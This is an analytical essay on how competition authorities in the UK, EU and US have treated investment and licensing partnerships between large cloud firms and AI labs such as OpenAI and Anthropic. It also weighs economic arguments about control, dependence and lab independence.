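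The argument that these deals rescue labs is most convincing for the early deals. The business newsletter innovest argues that companies first used the structure when an outright sale had become unlikely, and that the large firms only later saw its other advantages. The UK regulator's evidence supports this for Inflection, which had few users and would have struggled to carry out its plans alone. Each new model costs more to train than the last, so a lab in that position might have run out of money and closed. The deal gave its researchers the computing power to continue and its investors some of their money back.

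The later deals are harder to describe as rescues. Windsurf had recently received a $3 billion offer from OpenAI, and Cognition reported that Windsurf's revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter. Nvidia paid $17 billion for Groq's technology and team and valued Poolside at $12 billion. These companies might still have struggled to raise enough money for their next chip or model, but they probably had other choices.

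The two explanations can both be true of the same deal. Ferguson's remark about earlier enforcement implies that some firms would have bought the companies outright if they had expected a quick review. A struggling lab can't easily wait for a slow review, because its researchers may leave for competitors. But a deal that really rescues a weak lab should be relatively easy to approve. The UK regulator cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection 50 days after formally opening its investigation, although by then almost six months had passed since the announcement.

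## When merger law treats influence as control

Competition authorities can block a merger or make the companies undo it. They can use the same powers against a firm that has partnered with a lab without buying it, but only if the firm's influence over the lab counts as control or, in the US, if it has acquired some of the lab's shares or assets. The UK sets the threshold for control unusually low, yet its regulator did not open an in-depth investigation into any of the four AI partnerships it examined in 2024 and 2025.

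### The legal tests

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. *Legal control* is a controlling interest, normally more than half the votes. A firm has *de facto control* if it can determine another company's policy in practice without a majority, and *material influence* if it can only affect that policy. The CMA takes policy to mean how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. A partner firm that can veto some of a lab's plans may have material influence, but it has de facto control only if it can decide those plans.

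Material influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts or loans. A shareholder with less than 25% of the votes may be able to block important resolutions if few other shareholders vote. A lender may have influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changes its plans. The CMA may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. A partner firm can therefore influence an AI lab without using a veto, if the lab drops plans it expects the partner to oppose.

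The CMA can review a deal only if it is also large enough. At the time of the CMA's 2024 decisions, either the target needed UK revenue above £70 million, or the deal had to meet the 25% share-of-supply test that the CMA applied to Microsoft and Inflection. The CMA has four months to order an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal is completed or when the main facts become public, whichever is later.

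EU law has a single, higher threshold. The European Commission can review a deal only if one company gains the possibility of exercising *decisive influence* over another on a lasting basis. This usually means the power to impose or block the other company's most important decisions, such as its budget, business plan or choice of senior managers. Ordinary investor protections are not enough. In April 2024, a Commission spokesperson told journalists asking about Microsoft and OpenAI that the Commission had to find "a change of control on a lasting basis" before it could examine any harm to competition, according to Fortune (2024).

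US authorities don't have to prove control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to the purchase of any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts people who buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, to which it sold paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 30 years before the government sued. Like a cloud firm that invests in an AI lab today, du Pont was a supplier with a minority stake in one of its largest customers. The government would still have to show that a cloud firm's stake threatened competition.

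### When a licence alone can count

Authorities can treat a licence to use a lab's models as an acquisition, even if the partner firm buys no shares. In the UK, this depends on how much power the licence gives the firm over the lab. The CMA considers that, in some circumstances, a firm can gain material influence through rights to a lab's intellectual property, particularly exclusive rights, or through a contract that requires the lab to get the firm's consent before selling its technology. A licence can also form part of a business takeover, as the CMA found after Microsoft hired Inflection's team.

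Under the European Commission's guidance on its jurisdiction, a licence without other assets counts as a merger only if it is exclusive in at least one territory and transfers a business that already earns revenue. If a lab gave a cloud firm the exclusive right to sell its models in Europe and stopped selling them there itself, the cloud firm would take over the lab's European customers, so the Commission could treat the licence as a merger. If the lab kept selling in Europe, it would still have its business there, and the licence probably wouldn't count.

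Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI came closer to meeting this test than the later ones did. According to the CMA, the 2019 terms made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, and OpenAI gained some rights of its own in 2021. But OpenAI had hardly any revenue to transfer in 2019.

Exclusivity also matters under the US reporting rules. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI therefore became harder to challenge as an acquisition in each of the three jurisdictions when it stopped being exclusive in April 2026.

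### The UK decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA started looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 because it thought Microsoft might have gained de facto control of OpenAI through its part in Sam Altman's return as chief executive. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, and now had "a high degree" of it, but did not control OpenAI's policy. The CMA removed many of its examples from the published decision to protect the companies' secrets, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but can't check much of the evidence.

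Microsoft accepted during the investigation that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. This did Microsoft little harm because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed, and influence it already had could not count as a new merger.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, however, it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" to OpenAI's business and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position as leverage. OpenAI was preparing to restructure at the time and needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to draw the CMA's attention to Microsoft's power. The CMA also had both companies' internal documents, so it did not rely on OpenAI's account alone.

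#### Funding and governance

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but its formal rights were modest. Its voting rights were limited to typical investor protections, while the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's strategy and daily management. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include this right.

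Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, including before the two companies signed their 2023 agreements.

OpenAI later came to depend less on Microsoft for money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten by January 2025, and Altman was the only executive on it. The CMA thought the larger board might supervise decisions more closely.

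#### Altman's return

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It found that Microsoft had communicated very little with OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Altman. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but found that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part in his return. It also found that Microsoft's opinion on the new directors, which reached the board through Altman, had not been decisive.

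The text messages from Elon Musk's trial are broadly consistent with the view that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, since Larry Summers became a director despite Microsoft's doubts. Even if the messages had shown more influence, one success in a crisis would hardly prove that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy from then on.

#### Computing

The CMA's evidence on computing was stronger. OpenAI had to run all its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its need for computing grew very quickly. Internal documents suggested that Microsoft could use its control of this computing supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

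In January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms so that OpenAI could buy some of its computing elsewhere. The CMA noted important limits to the change, including Microsoft's continuing exclusivity over API services, and still found that Microsoft could use computing to exert "a high degree of influence". But it cited the change as a particular reason for concluding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

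A drawback of relying on the new terms is that companies under investigation can get a better result by loosening a contract shortly before the decision. There is no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI changed theirs for this reason, and OpenAI's need for more computing explains the change well enough. If the investigation did encourage Microsoft to agree, OpenAI gained some independence from Microsoft without an order from the CMA.

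#### Licence and consent rights

Microsoft's contract also restricted how OpenAI could use its own technology. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company built its product on OpenAI's API without OpenAI's help. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal, which Apple announced in 2024.

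These cases show why influence is hard to measure from outcomes. Microsoft may have been unable to stop OpenAI's deal with Apple, or it may not have wanted to. The failed collaboration more strongly suggests influence, but the CMA did not publish Microsoft's response to OpenAI's request, so it is unclear whether Microsoft refused.

Other decisions were clearly against Microsoft's commercial interests. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its own business customers. In 2024 OpenAI added features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. The decisive point for the CMA was that OpenAI had acted independently on computing, funding and deals with other companies. Microsoft used its influence to bring OpenAI's plans closer to its own, but it could not dictate them.

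### How a firm can deepen its influence without a review

The CMA can review a deal when a firm gains control for the first time or moves up from one level of control to the next. It can't review an increase within a level. Material influence covers a wide range, from a modest ability to affect a lab's policy to almost complete control over that policy, so a firm that already has a little influence can acquire much more without creating a new merger.

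Microsoft's history with OpenAI illustrates the problem. The CMA explained in a footnote why it had never reviewed the partnership at an earlier stage:

- In 2019 it didn't think the investment deserved an investigation, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK.
- In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements, which came with a $10 billion investment. The CMA took no action because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019, and the new agreements didn't change that.
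- By the time it investigated, it was too late to review the influence that Microsoft had gained in 2019.

The CMA therefore never assessed whether Microsoft's influence harmed competition in the UK. Each decision makes sense by itself. In 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation with no UK sales, and a regulator that reviewed every small investment in such companies would have little time for other work. But a partner firm that invests while a lab is too small to attract attention can gain influence that the CMA might have examined closely if the firm had acquired it later.

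The problem would be smaller if the four-month deadline restarted whenever a firm's influence grew substantially. But companies would then find it harder to know when a deal was safe from review, and might have to consult the CMA over each new contract. US authorities avoid the problem because they can challenge a share purchase long after it happened, as they did with du Pont.

The CMA also has powers outside merger law. In January 2025 it provisionally found, in a separate investigation of cloud services, that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in supplying specialised AI computing, and that partnerships with labs might be important in that market. Such an investigation can lead to remedies without the CMA finding that a cloud firm controls a lab.

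### The timing of the decision

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the decision the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The British government had removed the CMA's chair in January 2025, and the finance minister believed the chair did not share "the strategic direction that this government are taking", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had previously run Amazon's UK business.

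The campaign group Foxglove complained that the CMA had spent more than a year on the case and then found nothing wrong within weeks of Gurr's appointment. Ministers were openly pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, so it was reasonable to suspect that political pressure had affected the decision. But there is no direct evidence that anyone told the CMA how to decide this case.

The one-day gap between launch and decision proves little, although it looks odd. The CMA does much of its work before it formally launches an inquiry, and the timetable in its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) has the same gap, eight months before the chair's removal. The OpenAI decision also followed the CMA's approach to February 2023, when it saw no change in Microsoft's level of influence. The new computing terms gave the CMA another reason for its decision, but they were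 announced in the same month that the chair lost his job, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of his removal.

Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, said publicly that the partnership had not received a clean bill of health, and the decision contains the same warning. The CMA had found only that it lacked the power to review the partnership in its current form, and had not considered whether competition had suffered.

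### The other UK decisions

The CMA reached the same formal result in three other partnerships, but for different reasons.

| Partnership and date of decision | Influence | Size tests | Reason the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided | Too little influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Not met | Too small in the UK |
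| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Revenue test not met; share of supply not decided | Too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019 | Not decided | No move to de facto control |

Mistral was the easiest case because Microsoft's contract covered a fairly small part of the computing that Mistral had ordered. Microsoft also invested only €15 million in Mistral's €120 million bond issue, less than Nvidia did. The CMA still used the case to set out its test for contracts, which is whether they make a lab dependent on a cloud firm.

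MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised this test as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology firm in an AI developer, and suggested it might discourage investment. The later decisions don't support the broadest version of this fear, since the CMA applied the same approach to much larger deals and let them continue. But they did little to make the test more precise, and a lab still can't tell from them what share of its computing it can buy from one firm before it becomes dependent.

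Amazon's partnership with Anthropic had many more of the features that might create influence. Amazon invested $4 billion, supplied computing, worked with Anthropic on chips, distributed Anthropic's models through its cloud and held a non-exclusive licence to use them in its own services. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also describes rights that neither company had made public. Amazon was entitled to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about those issues.

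The CMA accepted that all of these ties could, in principle, contribute to material influence. Amazon denied having such influence. The CMA didn't have to decide whether it did, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the CMA found no product for which the two companies together made up a quarter of supply.

Google had similar consultation rights at Anthropic under a side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. The FTC staff did not name the companies with such rights, but the UK decisions show that both of Anthropic's main partners had them in 2024.

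The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) considers whether these rights gave Google more influence than its non-voting shares would suggest. The CMA thought they could in principle, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights. Google also had no seat on the board, and as far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked for Google. The contracts for computing and distribution were not exclusive.

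The comparison with other investors is less reassuring than it seems, because Google also supplied computing, sold Anthropic's models and built competing ones. Anthropic would therefore have had more reason to listen to Google than to an investment fund with identical rights, which could offer only its opinion. The CMA didn't treat the comparison as decisive. It also searched many internal documents for signs of influence from any other source and found none that amounted to material influence.

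Anthropic would probably pass the revenue test now. Its worldwide revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so even a very small British share would exceed the threshold, which has since risen to £100 million. Whether the CMA could review Amazon's later investments depends largely on whether Amazon already had material influence in 2024, which the CMA did not decide. The CMA could review the 2026 agreements if they first gave Amazon that influence, but not if they only increased existing influence without giving it de facto control. The position is clearer for Google, because the CMA found in 2024 that it had no material influence, so any it acquired afterwards would be new. It is unconfirmed whether the CMA has examined either firm's 2026 investments.

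### The EU and German conclusions on OpenAI

Germany's Federal Cartel Office was the first authority to reach a conclusion on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced that the partnership was not subject to German merger control because OpenAI had not had substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first invested in 2019. OpenAI's small size had also kept the partnership from being reviewed in the UK at the start. The German office said it might have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence, since OpenAI had become much more active in Germany.

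In June 2024 the European Commission's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said that a thorough review had not found that Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Decoder quotes her as saying, "we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over". She gave the review's conclusion without the kind of detailed evidence that the CMA later published, so it isn't clear how close Microsoft came to decisive influence.

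The two conclusions are compatible. Microsoft's influence was enough to meet the CMA's lowest level of control, but EU merger law has no such level, so the Commission could not have reviewed the same influence as a merger even if it had acted in 2019.

The Commission then planned to ask Microsoft's competitors whether the exclusivity clauses in its contract with OpenAI might harm competition, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). EU law restricts anticompetitive agreements between independent companies, so the Commission didn't need to prove control. It would instead have had to show how the clauses affected other cloud firms and their customers. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission reached a conclusion, but Microsoft and OpenAI ended the last of the exclusivity themselves in April 2026.

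### Reforms since 2025

In January 2026, the British government proposed to replace the open-ended test for material influence with a fixed list of factors. At present the CMA may consider any source of influence, and its guidance gives only examples. In its briefing *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, Linklaters describes the proposed list as exhaustive, but considers the change modest compared with the clear numerical thresholds used in other countries. The reform would also apply to de facto control.

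The CMA supported the proposal and asked for no further factors. It said the list was in line with its existing practice and would help companies know whether it could review their deals. If supply contracts and financial dependency are on the final list, the CMA could still investigate most of the ties between labs and cloud firms.

A fixed list would make the biggest difference for new kinds of tie. In the Google case, the CMA looked for influence of any "unspecified" kind. Under a fixed list, it could act on such influence only if it fitted one of the listed factors. Labs and technology firms have changed the form of their deals several times since 2019, so a list based on past deals could soon be incomplete. The government seems to have anticipated this, as Paul, Weiss' *UK Government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* reports that ministers would have the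 power to amend the thresholds.

Other responses to the proposals disagreed about the direction of reform. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that the CMA has stretched its tests to cover deals with minimal connection to the UK, and that closing the list doesn't go far enough. The law firm also wanted a minimum size for an acquisition. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, was more concerned about another government proposal, to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases with committees of the CMA's board. The group believes that this and other changes would "lock political pressure" into the system.

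Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* notes that the UK government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, before formally responding to the consultation. The government's *Refining our competition regime* still listed the responses as under analysis at the end of October. By then, the Starmer government that made the proposals had left office. It is unconfirmed whether the bill has become law.

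The European Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* reports that they cover AI and minority shareholdings that don't give control, and that they would treat mergers involving start-ups and small innovative companies more favourably. Guidelines explain how the Commission assesses deals that it already has the power to review, and Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU’s draft Merger Guidelines* notes that the underlying legal test is unchanged. A partner firm's stake in a lab would therefore still not be a merger if it gave no decisive influence, though it could become relevant if, for instance, the firm later bought another AI company. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has adopted the final version.

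In the US, the FTC proposed in June 2023 requiring companies that report a merger to identify board observers as well as directors and officers. It left observers out of the final rules, which it adopted in October 2024 and which took effect in February 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce challenged the new rules in court, and it is unconfirmed which version applies in December 2026. Three months after deciding not to collect this information routinely, the FTC told the judge in Musk's lawsuit that an observer might count as a director under the ban on shared directors, a position that the information would have helped it apply by finding such cases.

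## The dispute over competition and the independence of labs

Competition authorities closed most of their cases on these ties without deciding whether they harm competition. Critics think partner firms can deprive rival labs of computing power, lock in the labs they invest in and learn those labs' secrets. Defenders reply that without the partners' money and computers, no new lab could have challenged Google or Meta. Independence is a separate question, because a lab can compete hard with its partner and still let the partner's interests affect its safety decisions.

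### The FTC's three areas to watch

The FTC staff ended their 2025 report on the partnerships with three "areas to watch". The first was access to computing and skilled engineers. A cloud firm with a stake in one lab might limit the computing it sells to other labs, and an exclusive contract could deprive rival cloud firms of a customer large enough to justify expanding.

The staff had good evidence that computing was scarce. One cloud firm complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" (GPUs are the chips that most labs use). In 2023, a cloud firm wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity and couldn't commit to long contracts. These documents suggest that large customers crowded out small ones, but they don't establish that a cloud firm held back computing to protect its partner.

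The second area was the difficulty of switching cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. The third was access to sensitive information. One company in the study described the risk of a cloud firm "cloning" its partner's research, and a cloud firm expected to learn "the 'art' of refining" advanced models sooner through a partnership than through its own work.

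When the study began, FTC chair Lina Khan said the agency was examining whether the ties gave dominant firms "undue influence" or "privileged access" (Fortune, 2024). A year later, in the FTC's announcement of the results, she said that partnerships can lock labs in, keep essential resources from start-ups and expose sensitive information. The staff were more cautious, writing only that the partnerships "could" or "might" have such effects.

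Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report but rejected the whole section on areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accepted that the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked and that the company documents added valuable insights. But he argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

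Ferguson thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the large technology firms' dominance. He did not conclude that their partnerships with AI labs were harmless, and he wanted the FTC to make sure the firms didn't control AI innovators "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". He was equally worried that hasty regulation would stifle the industry or drive it abroad.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak and Ferguson joined each other's statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also voted to publish the report and rejected the same section. She accepted that the report "leaves no doubt about the significant roles" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI, and gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than was previously available. She wanted future work to examine whether contracts between these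 companies included terms that would restrict free speech in consumer products.

Some defenders of the industry went further than either commissioner. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* claims that the agency investigated and "found nothing". But the staff had not tested whether the partnerships harmed competition, so they could neither find harm nor rule it out. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs more carefully treats the study as a limited basis for future enforcement, and notes that Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, had continued to criticise large technology firms.

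### Whether a cloud firm would hold back a lab

Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products, for instance through "preferential access to compute". *AI Antitrust* (Bologa 2026) quotes her as an example of the growing support for intervention. But a cloud firm loses money when it turns customers away, so it has a financial reason to favour its own products only when the gain would exceed that loss.

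Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works this out for a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells its own application built on it. The company can give competing applications a slower or less capable service. In the model, it does so when:

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the company gains by drawing customers to its own application. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the company's profit margin on its application (m), its market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue it loses, which depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service (η) and the quality the rival receives (q). A company is therefore more likely to discriminate if its own application is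 very profitable, and less likely to do so if rivals can easily go elsewhere.

A cloud firm that competes with the labs it supplies faces the same choice, and its shareholdings change the result. In an invented example, a cloud firm could slow its service to Lab A. This would reduce Lab A's profit by $100 million and raise the profit of Lab B, a competitor, by $30 million. The cloud firm would gain $50 million from customers who moved to its own model, but lose $40 million because Lab A would buy less computing.

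| Cloud firm's shareholding | Its gain or loss from slowing down Lab A |
|---|---|
| None | +$10m |
| 15% of Lab A | −$5m |
| 15% of Lab B | +$14.5m |
| 15% of each | −$0.5m |

A stake in a lab gives a cloud firm a reason to treat that lab well and its competitors badly. Critics and defenders of these ties can both be right, because critics mainly worry about labs without a rich partner and defenders about labs that have one. Amazon now has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has less reason to harm either, but this doesn't help a lab in which it has no stake.

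Besanson applied the model to four companies using public data from April 2026. Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to discriminate. Anthropic had weak incentives in consumer products but stronger ones in coding, where Claude Code competes with other tools built on Claude. The model thus shows that an independent lab can also have reason to discriminate against companies that rely on it as a supplier. These results depend on Besanson's own judgement of several inputs, and the model has only one supplier, so it identifies where to look for discrimination but does not establish that any has happened.

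### Secrets and softer competition

A partner firm with access to a lab's methods can save itself years of research. According to an FTC blog post, a law professor warned at an FTC event that innovation in models and applications could decline because cloud firms can put other companies' ideas "directly into their own offerings". A lab that expects this has less reason to share its best work, or to do that work at all.

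Defenders can answer that labs knowingly sell this access. OpenAI received billions of dollars for its licence, much as a patent holder charges to license an invention. This answer works well for technology named in a contract, but less well for the sales data that a cloud firm collects as a reseller, because a lab may not know how the firm uses that data.

Partner firms may also compete less hard against a lab whose profits they share. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Google takes a customer from Anthropic who would be worth $100 in profit to either company, it gains $100 but loses $13.40 through its stake, for a net gain of $86.60. Microsoft's stake of about 25% in OpenAI would reduce a similar gain to about $75. Giving up votes doesn't remove this effect, since it comes from how the shareholder runs its own business. A firm that also supplies the lab's computing would lose some of its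 computing sales to the lab too.

Still, $86.60 is a good reason to compete, and Google continues to sell Gemini to the companies Anthropic wants as customers. The effect is probably small at these percentages. It would matter more if a partner's stake grew, or if several partners each held large stakes in the same few labs.

### The case for the partnerships

Labs needed more computing than they could pay for, and cloud firms could supply it before the labs had much revenue. One company in the FTC study believed that only a few developers could advance beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud firms were an important way for labs to stay ahead. If this is right, OpenAI would probably have been weaker without its partnership with Microsoft, and Google would have faced less competition.

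This defence is more convincing for the early deals than for the recent ones. Amazon and Google provided about $41 billion of the $141 billion Anthropic raised before its listing, so most of its money came from elsewhere. The partners are still hard to replace as suppliers of computing. Their support also puts companies without it at a disadvantage. At the FTC event, a reporter relayed one start-up's complaint that OpenAI, with $13 billion of funding, was now pursuing the same idea.

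Partnerships can also make models more useful to customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares two separate companies, one that develops a model and one that adapts it for customers, with a single merged company that does both. The merger removes the licence fee, so adapting the model becomes more profitable and the company does more of it. The experience it gains makes the next round of adaptation easier. But in the main analysis, the merged company can't switch to a newcomer's model, even if that model would be cheaper to adapt.

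A non-exclusive licence can provide much of this benefit without the drawbacks of exclusivity. Since April 2026, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of the revenue from products based on OpenAI's models, and it can also use Anthropic's models. The efficiency argument therefore supports close cooperation between a lab and a partner, but it doesn't by itself justify exclusivity.

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that a cloud firm would want weak labs. Computing and models are *complements*, products that are worth more together, so a cloud firm can charge more for computing when good, cheap models run on it. In 2008, economists at the FTC argued that a company with power in one market usually can't profit by extending it to another. They listed five conditions necessary for this to work, one of which was that the two products not be strong complements. The argument is weaker for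 Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell their own models and so may earn more when a rival's model does badly.

### Studies of influence and dependence

In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) reproduce and criticise the five conditions that the FTC's economists used to explain why Google was unlikely to misuse its purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising technology company. Competitors had warned that Google would combine DoubleClick with its own services and favour those services, which it later did. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that the standard economic tests underestimate the danger when a firm gains power over its suppliers or customers. The economists' prediction about DoubleClick was a serious failure, but the study examines only two mergers in detail, so it can't establish how often competitors' warnings turn out to be wrong.

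The study's new evidence is a count of investments by five large technology firms up to 2024, based on the commercial database PitchBook. Google made 5,899 of the 9,556 investments, or 62%, compared with 2,246 for Microsoft and 1,096 for Amazon. Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024, while its yearly investments rose to a peak of 743 in 2022 and then stayed above 600. The researchers argue that Google now gains influence through small stakes and other support that merger authorities never examine. They build on work by Cecilia Rikap, who describes "control beyond ownership" in AI, with particular attention to free cloud credits.

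These figures are good evidence of Google's reach but poor evidence of its control. The Google for Startups programme accounts for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024, and many companies in it receive help such as mentoring or cloud credits without giving up any shares. PitchBook counts this support as an investment, just as it counts a stake worth billions. The count also covers every industry. A start-up that has built its product on free Google credits may depend on Google, but the researchers would need to know how easily it could move to another provider to establish this.

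Other work addresses dependence on cloud firms more directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the world's cloud computing at over three-quarters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a 2023 claim that nearly every start-up and AI lab depends on these three firms for computing and customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a customer may choose among many models that all run on the same cloud or chips.

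Cen and colleagues tried to measure concentration across the industry. They searched for public documents about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. The most active 10% of companies took part in about 80% of the ties. Ties involving computing and hardware were the most concentrated, about as concentrated as if 18 equally active companies shared them all. The equivalent number for ties involving models was 28, although more than 1,200 companies appeared in that group.

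The researchers conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, but their measures don't all agree. The busiest 10% of companies increased their share of activity. The number of equally active companies that would produce the same level of concentration also grew, which normally means that concentration is falling. Both can happen when many small companies enter an industry while activity spreads across more of the large ones. The study also counts ties without weighting them, so a $10 billion contract can count for no more than a minor partnership.

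### What happened in 2025 and 2026

*Exploring Antitrust and Platform Power in Generative AI* (Kollnig and Li, 2023) said there was "a good chance" that established technology firms would earn vast profits from generative AI and impose "a monopoly tax on everyone else". It also said that it was very difficult for newcomers to build competitive models. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 counts against the second claim. The first has held up better, since Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, sell it computing and keep a fee when they resell its models.

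Critics also expected lock-in. But OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft stopped being exclusive, first for computing and then for sales, and Anthropic sells through all three large clouds. Cen and colleagues' data include a news report that OpenAI also serves its models through Google's cloud. Microsoft has introduced its own models and offers Anthropic's. Competition or scrutiny may have loosened these ties, or the labs' dependence may simply have spread to more firms.

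Competition best explains the end of Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI wanted to reach Amazon's customers, and Amazon offered it up to $50 billion and a large supply of chips. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract two months after that deal, though no authority had ordered them to. OpenAI could bargain because it had become valuable enough for another cloud firm to want it. A smaller lab might have stayed locked in until the contract expired.

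Regulatory scrutiny better explains earlier events, especially Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It may also have helped OpenAI in negotiations with Microsoft. According to press reports, OpenAI's executives discussed in 2025 whether to ask for a federal review of the contract, and such a threat is useful only if regulators seem likely to act. By April 2026, however, the British inquiry had been over for a year and US regulators had taken no action against the partnership.

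The labs have also come to depend on more companies. Anthropic has promised to pay Google until 2033 and Amazon until 2036, whereas strong competition among cloud firms should allow labs to get shorter contracts and smaller minimum payments. The chip shortage explains much of this, because it lets suppliers demand long commitments.

Some of the power may be moving from cloud firms to chipmakers. Nvidia, which owns shares in Anthropic, has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Bologa reports that the US Justice Department is asking about the deal. Ten civil society groups have urged European authorities to investigate it because they fear Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on one company's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other firms' hardware.

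Defenders of these ties can cite Microsoft's own models as evidence of new competition, while critics can cite them as evidence that a partner learned from OpenAI and then replaced some of the lab's products. Microsoft had a legal right to much of OpenAI's technology, and there is no public evidence that it misused the rest. Besanson thinks that Microsoft's decision in March 2026 to offer models from several developers has limited its ability to steer customers towards a favoured model, but Microsoft made that decision voluntarily and could reverse it.

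The rise in labs' valuations is also disputed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds to the criticism of circular spending, arguing that the cloud firm sets the valuation at which it invests and profits again when the next funding round raises it. This suspicion was reasonable while a few partners set the price. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so its partners no longer set its valuation, though their funding still supports its spending.

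### Whether partners weaken a lab's safety commitments

Large minimum payments can pressure a lab to release models before it thinks they are safe, even if it is free to sell anywhere. If Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon fall evenly over time, it owes them about $7 billion every three months, whether or not it has a new model to sell. It could afford a delay in December 2026 because it had so much cash, but a lab with less would find the same delay much harder.

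Ordinary investors and customers also want new models quickly, so a lab without a large partner would face some of this pressure too. But a partner with a copy of the model can act on its own, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India, while a shareholder without a copy could only have asked OpenAI to hurry.

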